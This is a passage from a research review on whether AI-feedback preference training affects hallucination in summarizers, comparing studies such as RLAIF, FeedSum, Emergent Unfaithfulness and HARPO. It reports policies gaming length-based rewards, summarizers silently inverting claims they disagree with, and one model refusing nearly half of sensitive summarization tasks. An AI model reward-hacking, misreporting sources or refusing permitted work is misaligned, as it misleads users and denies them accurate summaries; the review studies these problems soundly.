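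In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues found the reverse. Their judges ranked the human summary above a given model's summary in 70% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Fang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Nine models, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters | Five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
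| Instruction | Name the best summary | Score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and rank the summaries |
| Candidates | One human summary and one by a model | One human summary and five by the frontier models |
| Sources | CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum articles | Fiction, scientific papers, news, research talks and EU law |
| Main controls | Similar lengths, both orders | No judge's view of its own summary counts |
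| Human check of the verdicts | None | Crowd workers judged the same kinds of summaries |

The human summaries may have done so well in the second study because they were better than those in the first. Weaker competition doesn't explain it, since they faced much stronger models. Crowd workers also preferred these summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, so the judges broadly agreed with people. The first study has no such check, and its judges may have seen weaker human summaries, been worse at judging, or both.

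The instructions may also have contributed. A judge can ignore faithfulness if it only has to name the best summary, but not if it has to score faithfulness separately. However, the small judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study became easier to sway when the prompt named criteria, so a better prompt alone might not have changed the first result. A cleaner comparison would test both groups of judges on the same pairs of summaries with both kinds of prompt.

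Liu and colleagues excluded each judge's assessment of its own summary. When they put these assessments back in, the order of human and model summaries reversed for certain models and criteria. The exclusion can't remove a preference for machine-written text that all five judges share, but the human summaries won even though such a preference would have worked against them.

These judges scored human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while several models' summaries matched or slightly beat the human ones on coherence and conciseness. The human summaries still won overall, so polish did not outweigh content. They were also shorter relative to their sources on all five datasets, so a simple preference for length would have favored the models.

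This is the best evidence that a judge can reward faithful content over fluent prose, but it has two limitations. The human summaries were both more informative and more faithful, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the judges would have preferred a faithful summary to a more informative but less faithful one. The judges may also have favored some of the published human summaries because those summaries were in their training data.

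### Faithful answers against unfaithful ones

A more direct test gives the judge a source and two responses and fixes in advance which response is better. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, ContextualJudgeBench, with 2,000 pairs in eight groups that test whether a judge handles refusals, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness correctly. Some pairs come from existing human annotations, and others were made by having a model alter a response.

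The best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, barely reached 55% "consistent accuracy". This measure normally requires a judge to choose correctly when the pair is shown in both orders, so random answers would score about 25%. Xu and colleagues also tested 11 models trained specifically as judges, and none did better than o1.

The 55% is an average over all eight groups, so it doesn't give the success rate on faithfulness alone. The pairs are also deliberately difficult, and o1 is an old model by late-2026 standards. The result shows that o1 could not reliably apply such criteria to hard pairs, even when given the source.

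*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used more ordinary pairs. The researchers drew responses at random from 12 language models for three tasks: summarizing BBC articles from XSum, answering questions from web pages, and describing restaurants from structured data. OpenAI's o3 then chose the better response, and the researchers took the majority of three verdicts. They prompted o3 to consider hallucination, comprehensiveness and verbosity, as well as citations in the question-answering task, and to give the most weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness.

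To check these labels, three annotators with a journalism background judged 100 pairs from each task by the same criteria. Their majority judgment matched o3's on 81% of pairs overall and 82% of the XSum pairs. By the same arithmetic as at the start of this section, a judge could reach 82% by rewarding comprehensiveness, even if it missed many hallucinations, especially if the annotators missed them too. Some of the 12 models were made by OpenAI, as o3 was, so o3 may also have favored their outputs.

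The researchers used another 1,500 pairs to test eight existing reward models that had scored between 88.8% and 94.4% on RewardBench, a general test of chat, safety and reasoning.

| Pairs | Existing reward models | Reward model trained on o3's labels |
|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries | 73.0–80.4% | 85.6% |
| Average of the three tasks | 72.9–78.1% | 85.9% |

All the existing models did worse on these pairs than on RewardBench, and the model with the lowest RewardBench score did best on the pairs. A good result on a general test is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will score summaries.

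The improvement after training shows that a reward model can learn o3's preferences, but not how much of the improvement is in judging faithfulness, because the test also treated o3's choices as the correct answers. If o3 preferred a fuller summary with an invented detail, the reward model gained a point for preferring it too.

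## Does training on overall preferences raise or lower hallucination?

An AI labeler's tendencies affect the summarizer trained on its choices. Lee and colleagues trained two summarizers from the same SFT baseline, the smallest PaLM 2 model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. One was trained on the choices of the largest PaLM 2 model (RLAIF) and the other on the original human choices (RLHF). Three people then ranked the summaries of each test post from best to worst, without ties.

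The AI labels worked about as well as the human ones on overall preference. The raters preferred the RLAIF summary to the baseline's 71% of the time, and they preferred the RLHF summary to the baseline's 73% of the time. They split 50–50 between RLAIF and RLHF. They also preferred both policies' summaries to the ones Reddit users had written of their own posts, 79% of the time for RLAIF and 80% for RLHF.

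### How much of the gain comes from length?

The trained policies also wrote more. Their summaries averaged 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for the baseline. Raters may have rewarded the extra length itself, so Lee and colleagues estimated how often each policy would win if both summaries were equally long. For each pair of policies, they fitted a logistic regression to the raters' verdicts:

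chance that A wins = σ(a + b × length of A's summary / length of B's summary)

The fit finds the values of a and b that best match the verdicts. The length-adjusted win rate is the curve's value at a length ratio of 1.

| Comparison | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF with the smallest PaLM 2 as labeler, against SFT | 68% | 59% |
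| d-RLAIF (also with the smallest PaLM 2), against SFT | 74% | 65% |

RLAIF's results give a rough estimate of how steep such a curve can be. The average RLAIF summary was 1.24 times as long as the average baseline summary. If RLAIF's chance of winning is 71% at that ratio and 59% at equal length, b is about 2.2, and an RLAIF summary 10% longer than its rival wins about 64% of the time. By this estimate, length accounts for more than half of the 21 percentage points by which RLAIF's win rate exceeds 50%.

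Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. The curve at a ratio of 1 depends heavily on posts whose two summaries happened to be about equally long, and these posts may be unusual. Longer summaries also tend to cover more, so the adjustment may remove credit for useful information as well as for padding. The RLAIF and RLHF summaries differed by only three characters on average, yet the adjustment moved their result by three points, which suggests that the adjusted figures are rough. The researchers would prefer to train all policies to write summaries of similar length.

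Stiennon and colleagues found a smaller effect of length in their human-feedback study. They fitted one regression to all their comparisons, using the identity of each policy and the log of the length ratio as inputs. Length explained about a third of the gap between their largest human-feedback model and its supervised baseline. The human-feedback model also beat the baseline at every summary length they examined.

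The results for the smallest labeler give reason to doubt that the wins reflect better fact-checking. It agreed with people much less often than the largest labeler and had a stronger position bias, yet the policy trained on its labels did about as well. The difference between 68% and 71% was not statistically significant and disappeared after the length adjustment. Perhaps both labelers passed on the same easily learned preference, such as one for fuller summaries.

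In another experiment, a policy trained on labels from the "Detailed" prompt, which names accuracy as a criterion and asks for reasoning, beat one trained on labels from the "Base" prompt in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after adjusting for length. The prompts differ in both criteria and reasoning, and the raters judged overall quality, so the advantage could have nothing to do with accuracy.

### Training on length alone

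Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the gain from RLHF depends on length. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three kinds of preferences, none of them about summarization: human choices between answers to open questions, upvotes on answers to technical questions, and dialogue responses that a language model had generated to be better or worse by design.

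They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared the rewards within each group. If training had mainly improved content, rewards should have risen among answers of similar length. Gains within these groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward for open questions, 27% for dialogue, and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit before training.

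The researchers then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target, regardless of what the answer contains. Language models prompted to simulate human annotators then compared the trained policies with the SFT baseline.

| | Open questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
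|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT baseline | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The simulated annotators' preference for long answers can't explain all of this. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the SFT baseline, those picks won only 48% of comparisons on open questions and 52% in dialogue, although they were longer than the length-trained policy's answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty makes the difference, because a policy that has to stay close to the baseline can't easily fill space with repetition and so learns to write more descriptive answers.

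A length-only reward doesn't distinguish supported statements from invented ones. A policy can therefore win more comparisons judged by AI even if nothing in its training favors accuracy. The researchers didn't count unsupported statements, so the study doesn't show whether the longer answers contained more invented content. A summarizer may also behave differently, since it can lengthen a summary with real details from the source.

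The reward models' preference for length was hard to remove. For open questions, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced this to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. It had apparently learned little besides length from the human labels. Summarization preferences seem to carry more information. Lee and colleagues' reward models matched held-out human choices on 79.3% of pairs when trained on human labels and 74.2% when trained on AI labels.

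### Hallucinations in the RLAIF and RLHF summaries

Lee and colleagues read summaries by the RLAIF and RLHF policies side by side, but didn't measure a hallucination rate for any of their policies. Many of the summaries were similar, but in some cases the RLHF summary contained plausible-sounding hallucinations that the RLAIF summary did not.

The paper gives three examples. One is the RLHF summary that gives the writer's age as 20. In another, the writer slept through a class on Rosh Hashanah, and only the RLHF summary adds an insult about the writer's own laziness. In the third, a woman is often described as "good" in the RLAIF summary and as "boring" in the RLHF summary.

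The RLAIF summaries had a different weakness. They were sometimes less fluent, and the researchers show three with run-on sentences. They also note that several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post didn't ask this, even implicitly. They list this under fluency, but a question the writer never asked is an extrinsic hallucination. The RLAIF policy also gave the wrong price in the gaming-PC example. Both policies hallucinated, and we can't tell from the examples which did so more often.

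To check their impressions, the researchers had annotators rank RLHF and RLAIF summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy wrote each summary. The scores didn't differ significantly, but a test this small could easily miss a real difference. Suppose that for ten posts only the RLHF summary contained a hallucination, and for three posts only the RLAIF summary did. A standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.09, which is not significant. The researchers leave the question to more systematic work.

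The inspection and the blind ranking compared AI feedback with human feedback. Neither compared the trained policies with the SFT baseline, so even a clear result couldn't have shown whether preference training itself raised or lowered hallucination.

### Accuracy after training on human preferences

Stiennon and colleagues compared models trained on human feedback with supervised baselines. Labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The human-feedback models scored higher on all four, including accuracy, and improved most in coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the largest human-feedback model, compared with 20% for its baseline.

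Their accuracy scale limited a summary's score to 5 if it included even a minor statement that was missing from the post or contradicted it, and a substantial one lowered the score to about 4. A higher average is therefore evidence of more faithful summaries, but it can't be converted into a hallucination rate. An average of 6.4 could mean that 30% of summaries were unfaithful (70% scoring 7 and 30% scoring 5) or that 20% were (80% scoring 7 and 20% scoring 4).

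Careful supervision of the labelers may have helped. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the research team. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers judged by their own criteria and missed many errors in confident text.

These labelers penalized invented content in at least some cases. On news articles, they preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, which surprised the researchers. The researchers reviewed 20 cases where the reference lost by a wide margin. Ten of those references contained information that wasn't in the article, and thirteen left out a key point, so the labelers may also have been objecting to omissions.

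The labelers didn't always put accuracy first, though. In one post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, and she worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions the bridal party but also says she has doubts about whether to try on dresses, which she doesn't say. The other says only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues judged the second summary entirely accurate but too narrow. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often labelers made such choices. But a reward model trained on the majority's choice would learn to score the inaccurate summary higher.

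The gain in accuracy also applies only to a moderate amount of training. The final policies had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their baselines. The researchers' most heavily optimized policy, trained against an earlier reward model, reached a divergence of 250, and people clearly preferred the reference summaries to its output. Labelers gave only overall preferences in that experiment, so we don't know whether accuracy declined before or after other qualities. Lee and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient as the final policies, 0.05, but their policies may have diverged by a different amount because the coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

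### An automatic check of the same summaries

OpenAI published summaries from its human-feedback policy. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) later compared these with summaries from their own method in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They scored OpenAI's summaries with the large entailment classifier from *TRUE* and the question-answering metric Q². The supervised model in the table is their own and has 11 billion parameters.

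| Source and summarizer | Summaries classified as entailed | Q² | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised | 94.11% | 74.34 | 27.69 |
| Reddit, human feedback | 94.56% | 74.19 | 37.12 |
| News, supervised | 92.53% | 69.52 | 30.14 |
| News, human feedback | 91.48% | 70.42 | 32.73 |

Both summarizers were trained on Reddit posts, so the news articles test whether what they learned carries over to other text. The differences in faithfulness are tiny, and the two metrics rank the summarizers in opposite order on both kinds of text. The classifier also makes errors, so a half-point gap on Reddit is weak evidence of a real difference.

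However, the human-feedback summaries of Reddit posts were 34% longer than the supervised ones, which gave them more room for errors. If both had contained the same number of errors per word, and the errors were independent, about 7.8% of the human-feedback summaries would have failed the entailment check, but only 5.4% did. They also copied slightly less from the posts, so copying doesn't explain the result.

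This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison doesn't test the same model before and after human feedback. It leaves out OpenAI's SFT baseline, and Roit and colleagues' supervised model differs from that baseline in size and design. The human-feedback policy might have been just as faithful per word before it received any feedback. Still, the results make it unlikely that human feedback caused a large rise in hallucination on Reddit posts, at least of the kinds these metrics detect.

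### Summaries of sources that a model disagrees with

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) follows the same models through each stage of training and tests how they summarize a source containing a claim they have learned to regard as false or harmful. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of a research announcement. Each pair differs only in the central claim, which the model was expected to accept in one version and reject in the other. The researchers asked 22 models and training checkpoints to summarize each document in one sentence, and a language model judged whether the summary reported the claim as written. The judge agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 100 items (kappa 0.95).

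Four models could be tested at three stages of training: after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage of faithful summaries at each stage.

| Model | Sources the model agrees with | Sources it disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 95.9 → 96.2 → 96.4 | 89.6 → 70.1 → 73.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 97.1 → 96.7 → 96.6 | 92.9 → 65.5 → 65.2 |
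| OLMo 3 7B | 99.3 → 98.1 → 98.4 | 94.3 → 86.8 → 86.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.9 → 96.6 → 96.9 | 86.6 → 71.9 → 75.9 |

Preference training made almost no difference to faithfulness when the source agreed with a model's beliefs, but when the source contradicted them, faithfulness fell by 7 to 27 points during DPO and recovered little afterwards. On documents where the models should have no firm beliefs, such as those on political questions, the faithfulness gap between the two versions stayed close to zero.

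Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this problem from hallucination because the model changes content in the source instead of inventing new content. But their most serious category, "silent inversion", fits the definition of an intrinsic hallucination. In one example, a document claims that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, and GPT-4o's summary says the study found no evidence of harm, without disclosing the change. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries with silent inversions rose from 6.2% before DPO to 46.9% after it.

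Other outputs that this study counts as unfaithful contain no hallucination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of the 22 models, 32.3 points, but on the sensitive documents it refused to summarize 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim only 1.3% of the time. The overall gap is therefore not a hallucination rate.

The test can also miss errors that matter in ordinary summaries, such as an invented age or month, because the judge looked only at how a summary treated the central claim. And the test documents state their claims as firmly as possible. When the researchers gave seven finished models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently inverted the claim. The models mostly weakened the claims instead, for example by writing that the author "claims" something the post presents as fact.

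### Which part of the training is responsible?

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn this behavior from preference data because annotators or AI judges reject responses that repeat harmful claims, even when the task is only to report them. To test the role of safety data, they ran the Tulu 3 training themselves on an 8-billion-parameter model, once with safety data and once without. After DPO, removing the safety data narrowed the gap on sensitive documents from 40.4 points to 32.9, but left most of it.

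A reward model can also favor unfaithful responses. The team scored matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses with the public Tulu 3 reward model. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on sensitive ones, but in only 23.1% of pairs for documents that contained a plain factual error. This last subset covered only 52 documents, and the team wrote the responses from templates. When they used real model outputs for the sensitive documents, the reward model showed no significant preference.

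When the researchers repeated the DPO stage for Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was always the chosen one, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. DPO therefore doesn't have to produce the full effect. The smaller training set may also have left the policy closer to its SFT baseline, and they didn't measure whether the new model had become less safe or less capable.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI feedback, because none compares a model trained on AI labels with a copy trained on human labels for the same pairs. OLMo 3's developers used AI judges for preference data, so part of its decline may come from the AI judges' choices, but human annotators who dislike harmful claims could cause the same decline. Zahraei and colleagues also caution that they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the preferences it learns from, which would require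 training with several algorithms on identical data.

### Why leaderboards can't settle it

Public leaderboards such as Vectara's compare only finished models, so a low hallucination rate can't be credited to AI feedback just because the developer is known to use it. Developers of leading models seldom disclose which preference pairs came from people and which from AI judges, what instructions they gave the judges, or how much the hallucination rate changed at each stage of training. Two models can also differ in size, in their original training data and in their example summaries, any of which could explain the difference between their scores.

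Before preference training, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model was more faithful than the 8-billion-parameter one on sources that the models disagree with, at 92.9% against 89.6%. In the final versions, the larger model is less faithful on these sources, at 65.2% against 73.2%. A reader who saw only the final scores, as on a leaderboard, could wrongly conclude that the larger model had always been worse at reporting such sources.

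## Does more detailed AI feedback reduce hallucination?

To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers have to train the same policy several times and change only the feedback. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They took 14,000 documents from seven datasets, including news, interviews, government reports and medical papers, and had three older summarizers, such as BART, and ten large language models (LLMs) summarize each one. AI labelers then scored about 125,000 of the summaries in four ways to create a dataset called FeedSum.

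| Feedback | Labeler | What the labeler returns |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Llama 3 8B | One overall score from 1 to 5 |
| C2 | Llama 3 70B | One overall score from 1 to 5 |
| C3 | Llama 3 70B | Separate scores from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness |
| C4 | Llama 3 70B | Percentages for the same three qualities, based on checks of single sentences and facts |

The prompt for the overall scores asks only about the summary's quality, from "bad" to "perfect", and doesn't mention accuracy. The C3 prompt for faithfulness defines the term and mentions penalizing hallucinated facts. For C4, the researchers used FineSurE, their lead author's earlier method, which scores faithfulness as the share of sentences without an error. For the other two qualities, a language model first splits the human-written reference summary into short "key facts", and the labeler looks for these in the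 new summary:

completeness = key facts included / all key facts

conciseness = sentences that contain a key fact / all sentences

C4 therefore uses human-written summaries, which the other labelers don't have. Its advantage may come partly from this extra information, not only from the finer checks.

The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs. A chosen summary had to score at least 4, or 80%, and the rejected one at least one point, or 20 percentage points, lower. For C3 and C4, they averaged the scores for the three qualities. They then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B with DPO on 92,000 pairs of each kind.

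One published C4 pair summarizes a radio report on the Pakistani president's visit to Washington. The chosen summary scored 100% for both faithfulness and conciseness, while the rejected one scored 25% for faithfulness and 50% for conciseness. Both scored 60% for completeness, the share of key facts covered, so completeness played no part in the choice. The rejected summary describes an attack on the US embassy in Islamabad, but the report as printed mentions only "the attack".

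The average can also favor the less faithful summary. Suppose one summary scores 75% for faithfulness, 80% for completeness and 100% for conciseness, which averages 85%. A fully faithful summary that scores 40% for completeness and 50% for conciseness averages 63%, so it becomes the rejected one.

### How faithful were the trained summarizers?

The table gives the percentage of faithful sentences in each policy's summaries. Crowd workers checked 70 summaries per policy. The two automated evaluators checked summaries of 1,400 documents.

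| Training feedback | Crowd workers | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| C1: small labeler, overall score | 86.8 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| C2: large labeler, overall score | 94.7 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| C3: large labeler, separate scores | 92.5 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| C4: large labeler, sentence and fact checks | 98.0 | 93.1 | 90.1 |

The small labeler's scores made the policy hallucinate more. Crowd workers' ratings rose for completeness, from 63.6% to 66.9%, and for conciseness, from 78.4% to 82.6%. The average of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness therefore improved even though faithfulness declined, as one would expect if AI feedback rewards other qualities at the expense of accuracy.

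The large labeler's overall scores had the opposite effect, although they came from the same prompt. A capable labeler can apparently reward faithfulness without being told to. Asking it for three separate scores brought no clear further gain, but the sentence and fact checks did. With these checks, the 8B policy surpassed the untrained 70B model, which crowd workers rated at 95.3%.

The human evaluation covered only 420 summaries, including those from the untrained 70B model. If the summaries averaged four sentences and errors were independent, each percentage in the first column would have a standard error of one to two points. Chance could then explain the drop after C1 and the difference between C2 and C3, but not the rise to 98.0%. The drop after C1 is still probably real, because it also appeared in both automated evaluators' scores on the larger sample.

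The automated scores have a different weakness. The main evaluator is FineSurE with Llama 3 70B, the same method and model that produced the C4 feedback, so a policy that had learned to exploit this labeler's errors would also score well on the test. When Song and colleagues kept the method but replaced Llama with GPT-4o, the gain from C4 shrank from 6.7 points to 3.7. But the crowd workers found a gain of 7.8 points, which is good evidence that the improvement is real.

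The benefit of a large labeler's overall scores may depend on the model being trained. In a repeat with the much smaller Gemma 2B, automated faithfulness was 55.8% before training. The small labeler again lowered it, to 50.7% (C1), and the detailed checks again raised it, to 58.8% (C3) and 61.3% (C4), but the large labeler's overall scores left it almost unchanged at 55.6% (C2). Gemma also broke down on long documents, in one case repeating a single word dozens of times, so its scores reflect more than hallucination.

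The detail of the feedback mattered more than the number of pairs. Llama 3 8B scored 91.3% on the main automated evaluation with 5,000 C4 pairs, and at most 88.9% with 92,000 pairs of any other kind. Faithfulness stopped rising after about 23,000 C4 pairs.

### Why coarse scores teach less

The four kinds of feedback led to very different pairs:

| Feedback | Chosen summaries written by LLMs | Rejected summaries written by older models |
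|---|---|---|
| C1 | 89.3% | 60.7% |
| C2 | 93.8% | 74.4% |
| C3 | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| C4 | 80.7% | 30.9% |

The older models were 3 of the 13 summarizers, so they would supply about 23% of the rejected summaries if the labels didn't depend on the type of model. Under C2 and C3, they supplied three to four times that share, because the labeler rarely scored an LLM's summary below 4. Under C4, most of the rejected summaries came from LLMs.

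Song and colleagues blame this lack of variety for the small gains from coarse scores. An LLM's summary differs from one by BART in wording, structure and fluency, so DPO can separate the two without considering unsupported statements. Llama 3 8B already writes like an LLM, so it gains little from learning not to write like BART. Two LLM summaries of the same document are more alike in style, so they differ mainly in their errors and omissions.

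More accurate scores alone don't seem to be enough to make a policy more faithful. For single summaries, the feedback's correlation with human ratings from another dataset, UniSumEval, was 0.36 for C1, 0.47 for C2, 0.59 for C3 and 0.65 for C4. C3 agreed with people considerably better than C2, yet the policy trained on C3 was about as faithful as the one trained on C2.

### Detailed feedback can still lower faithfulness

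The researchers also trained policies on one C4 quality at a time. The main automated evaluator gave these percentages:

| Basis for choosing summaries | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Faithfulness only | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Completeness only | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 |
| Conciseness only | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 |
| Average of all three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

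Rewarding completeness alone cut faithfulness by 1.8 points. The drop is small and comes from one automated test, but it is in the expected direction. An invented detail matches no key fact, so it neither raises nor lowers the completeness score. Training on the average kept nearly all of the gain in faithfulness and also improved completeness.

The training algorithm mattered as much as the feedback. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a reward model, made the policy worse on all three qualities and left faithfulness at 84.2%. The 8B reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the 70B model's evaluations. Song and colleagues suspect that the reward model couldn't condense three qualities into one reliable score. Lee and colleagues' RLAIF also relied on a reward model, so better labels might have helped their policy less than the DPO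 results suggest.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single summaries marked good or bad instead of from pairs, lowered faithfulness further, to 80.9%. But it raised conciseness to 78.8%, so the average of the three qualities was 73.0%. That is almost the same as DPO's 73.5% and well above the untrained model's 63.2%. A developer who tracked only the average would miss the increase in hallucination.

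### Pairs that differ by planned errors

If a language model edits one summary to make the other, no labeler has to judge which is better. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit summaries of hospital notes in two ways. In one, the models added hallucinations to a reference summary, and the original became the chosen summary. In the other, they corrected a summary by the small model GPT-2, and the corrected version became the chosen one.

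Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each trained policy with those of its SFT baseline, with no ties allowed. They looked for missing or incorrect information that could lead to mistakes in treatment. DPO trained on errors planted by GPT-4 won 78% of comparisons for GPT-2 and 60% for Llama 2 7B. The first result is strong, but a 60% win rate on 50 summaries is hard to distinguish from chance. The students also counted omissions, so the wins don't measure hallucination alone.

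The edits often failed to do what the researchers intended. A doctor and two medical students reviewed a sample of ten and judged that only 54% of GPT-4's instructions for planting hallucinations would produce one. Instructions to leave something out worked 72% of the time, compared with 35% for instructions to add something. As a result, many of the "hallucinated" summaries were mainly incomplete.

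GPT-4's corrections were worse. Only 12% of its instructions to delete something improved accuracy. The reviewers preferred its corrected summary to GPT-2's original only 27% of the time, so most of these pairs may have had reversed labels. Training on them still helped GPT-2, which won 72% of comparisons after DPO, but left Llama 2 well behind its SFT baseline.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 5,000 of these clinical pairs and tested it on their own documents. Their reported scores imply that faithfulness fell from 86.4% to about 79%. They attribute the decline to the small number of pairs and the narrow subject. The number can't be the main reason, since 5,000 FeedSum pairs raised faithfulness to 91.3%. The medical subject, the faulty edits or both could explain the decline.

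In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) controlled the planted errors more tightly. A program finds the names and numbers in a reference summary, and a language model replaces them with false but similar values, which produces intrinsic hallucinations. Llama 3.1 8B then paraphrases some sentences and adds unsupported details, which produces extrinsic hallucinations. The unaltered reference is the chosen summary. The researchers trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and had GPT-4o split each summary into statements and check them against the source. The table shows the share of supported statements.

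| Model size | Untrained | SFT on the references | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO reduced the share of unsupported statements by roughly a fifth at every model size, compared with the untrained models. But in the two larger models, ordinary fine-tuning on the reference summaries did just as well, so the rejected summaries added no measurable benefit. The gain in the smallest model is also uncertain, because its untrained score is 0.74 in a second version of the results and its DPO score has a standard deviation of 0.04.

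The effect depended on how the researchers planted the errors. When they only swapped names and numbers, the smallest model scored 0.71. Adding a little unsupported detail raised this to 0.77, but adding a lot brought it back to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that if the rejected summary strays too far from the original, the policy learns the style of the chosen text instead of its accuracy. FeedSum's coarse scores may have created the same problem by pairing LLM summaries with those of older models.

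No one rated the *TrueBrief* summaries, but the researchers checked their metric on RAGTruth summaries with human labels. The metric averaged 0.97 for faithful summaries and 0.81 for hallucinated ones.

### Feedback from a hallucination detector

The best human evidence from later work comes from Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. They had Llama 3.1 8B turn hospital notes into plain-language summaries for patients. A detector marked possible errors, the model revised the marked passages, and the two steps repeated until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a limit. They then used the revision as the chosen summary and the original as the rejected one. In the best version, the detector was MedCat, a program that links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard vocabularies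 and flags summary terms that the notes don't support. The feedback therefore combined a specialized checker with a language model's corrections.

Two clinicians, who didn't know which system had written which summary, marked the hallucinations independently, and the team resolved their disagreements.

| System | Unsupported | Contradicted by the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
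| SFT on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Untrained model with MedCat-guided revision | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on the original and revised summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, probably because clinicians know things about a patient that the notes don't contain. In FeedSum, which used general documents, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on human reference summaries also lowered its automated faithfulness score from 86.4% to 77.4%.

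DPO roughly halved the total number of hallucinations, from 29 to 15. All of the improvement was in unsupported statements (extrinsic hallucinations), while the number of contradictions stayed at eight. This is puzzling because the revisions had removed contradictions and left most of the unsupported statements in place, so the policy evidently did not just learn to imitate the revisions. Part of the pattern may be noise, since the counts are small. Even the fall in the total is only borderline significant (p of about 0.05) if each hallucination is an independent event. Seethakantha and colleagues also report only the better of their two detectors for this method, which could exaggerate the improvement.

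The clinicians did not rate the summaries worse in other ways. Average relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, and fluency stayed at 4.05. A single clinician also counted fewer hallucinations in summaries from two smaller models, with the count falling from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B.

### Writing quality against faithfulness

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, compares the two kinds of reward more directly. The researchers trained one reward model to find hallucinated passages, using hallucinations that people had marked, and to compare two texts for writing quality, using preference pairs from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that includes creative writing. They then used it to train Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning. The hallucination reward is 1 if the reward model finds no hallucinated passage. Otherwise it is negative, in proportion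 to the share of the text that is hallucinated. The writing reward depends on qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and novelty, but not on faithfulness.

The researchers tried each reward alone, the average of the two, and a "gated" version that gives the writing reward only if the reward model detects no hallucination in the text. They tested the policies on 831 documents from Vectara's leaderboard.

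| Reward | Summaries judged hallucinated | Creative writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.34% | 16.95 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 |
| Hallucination only | 0.72% | 9.74 |
| Average of both | 3.73% | 28.83 |
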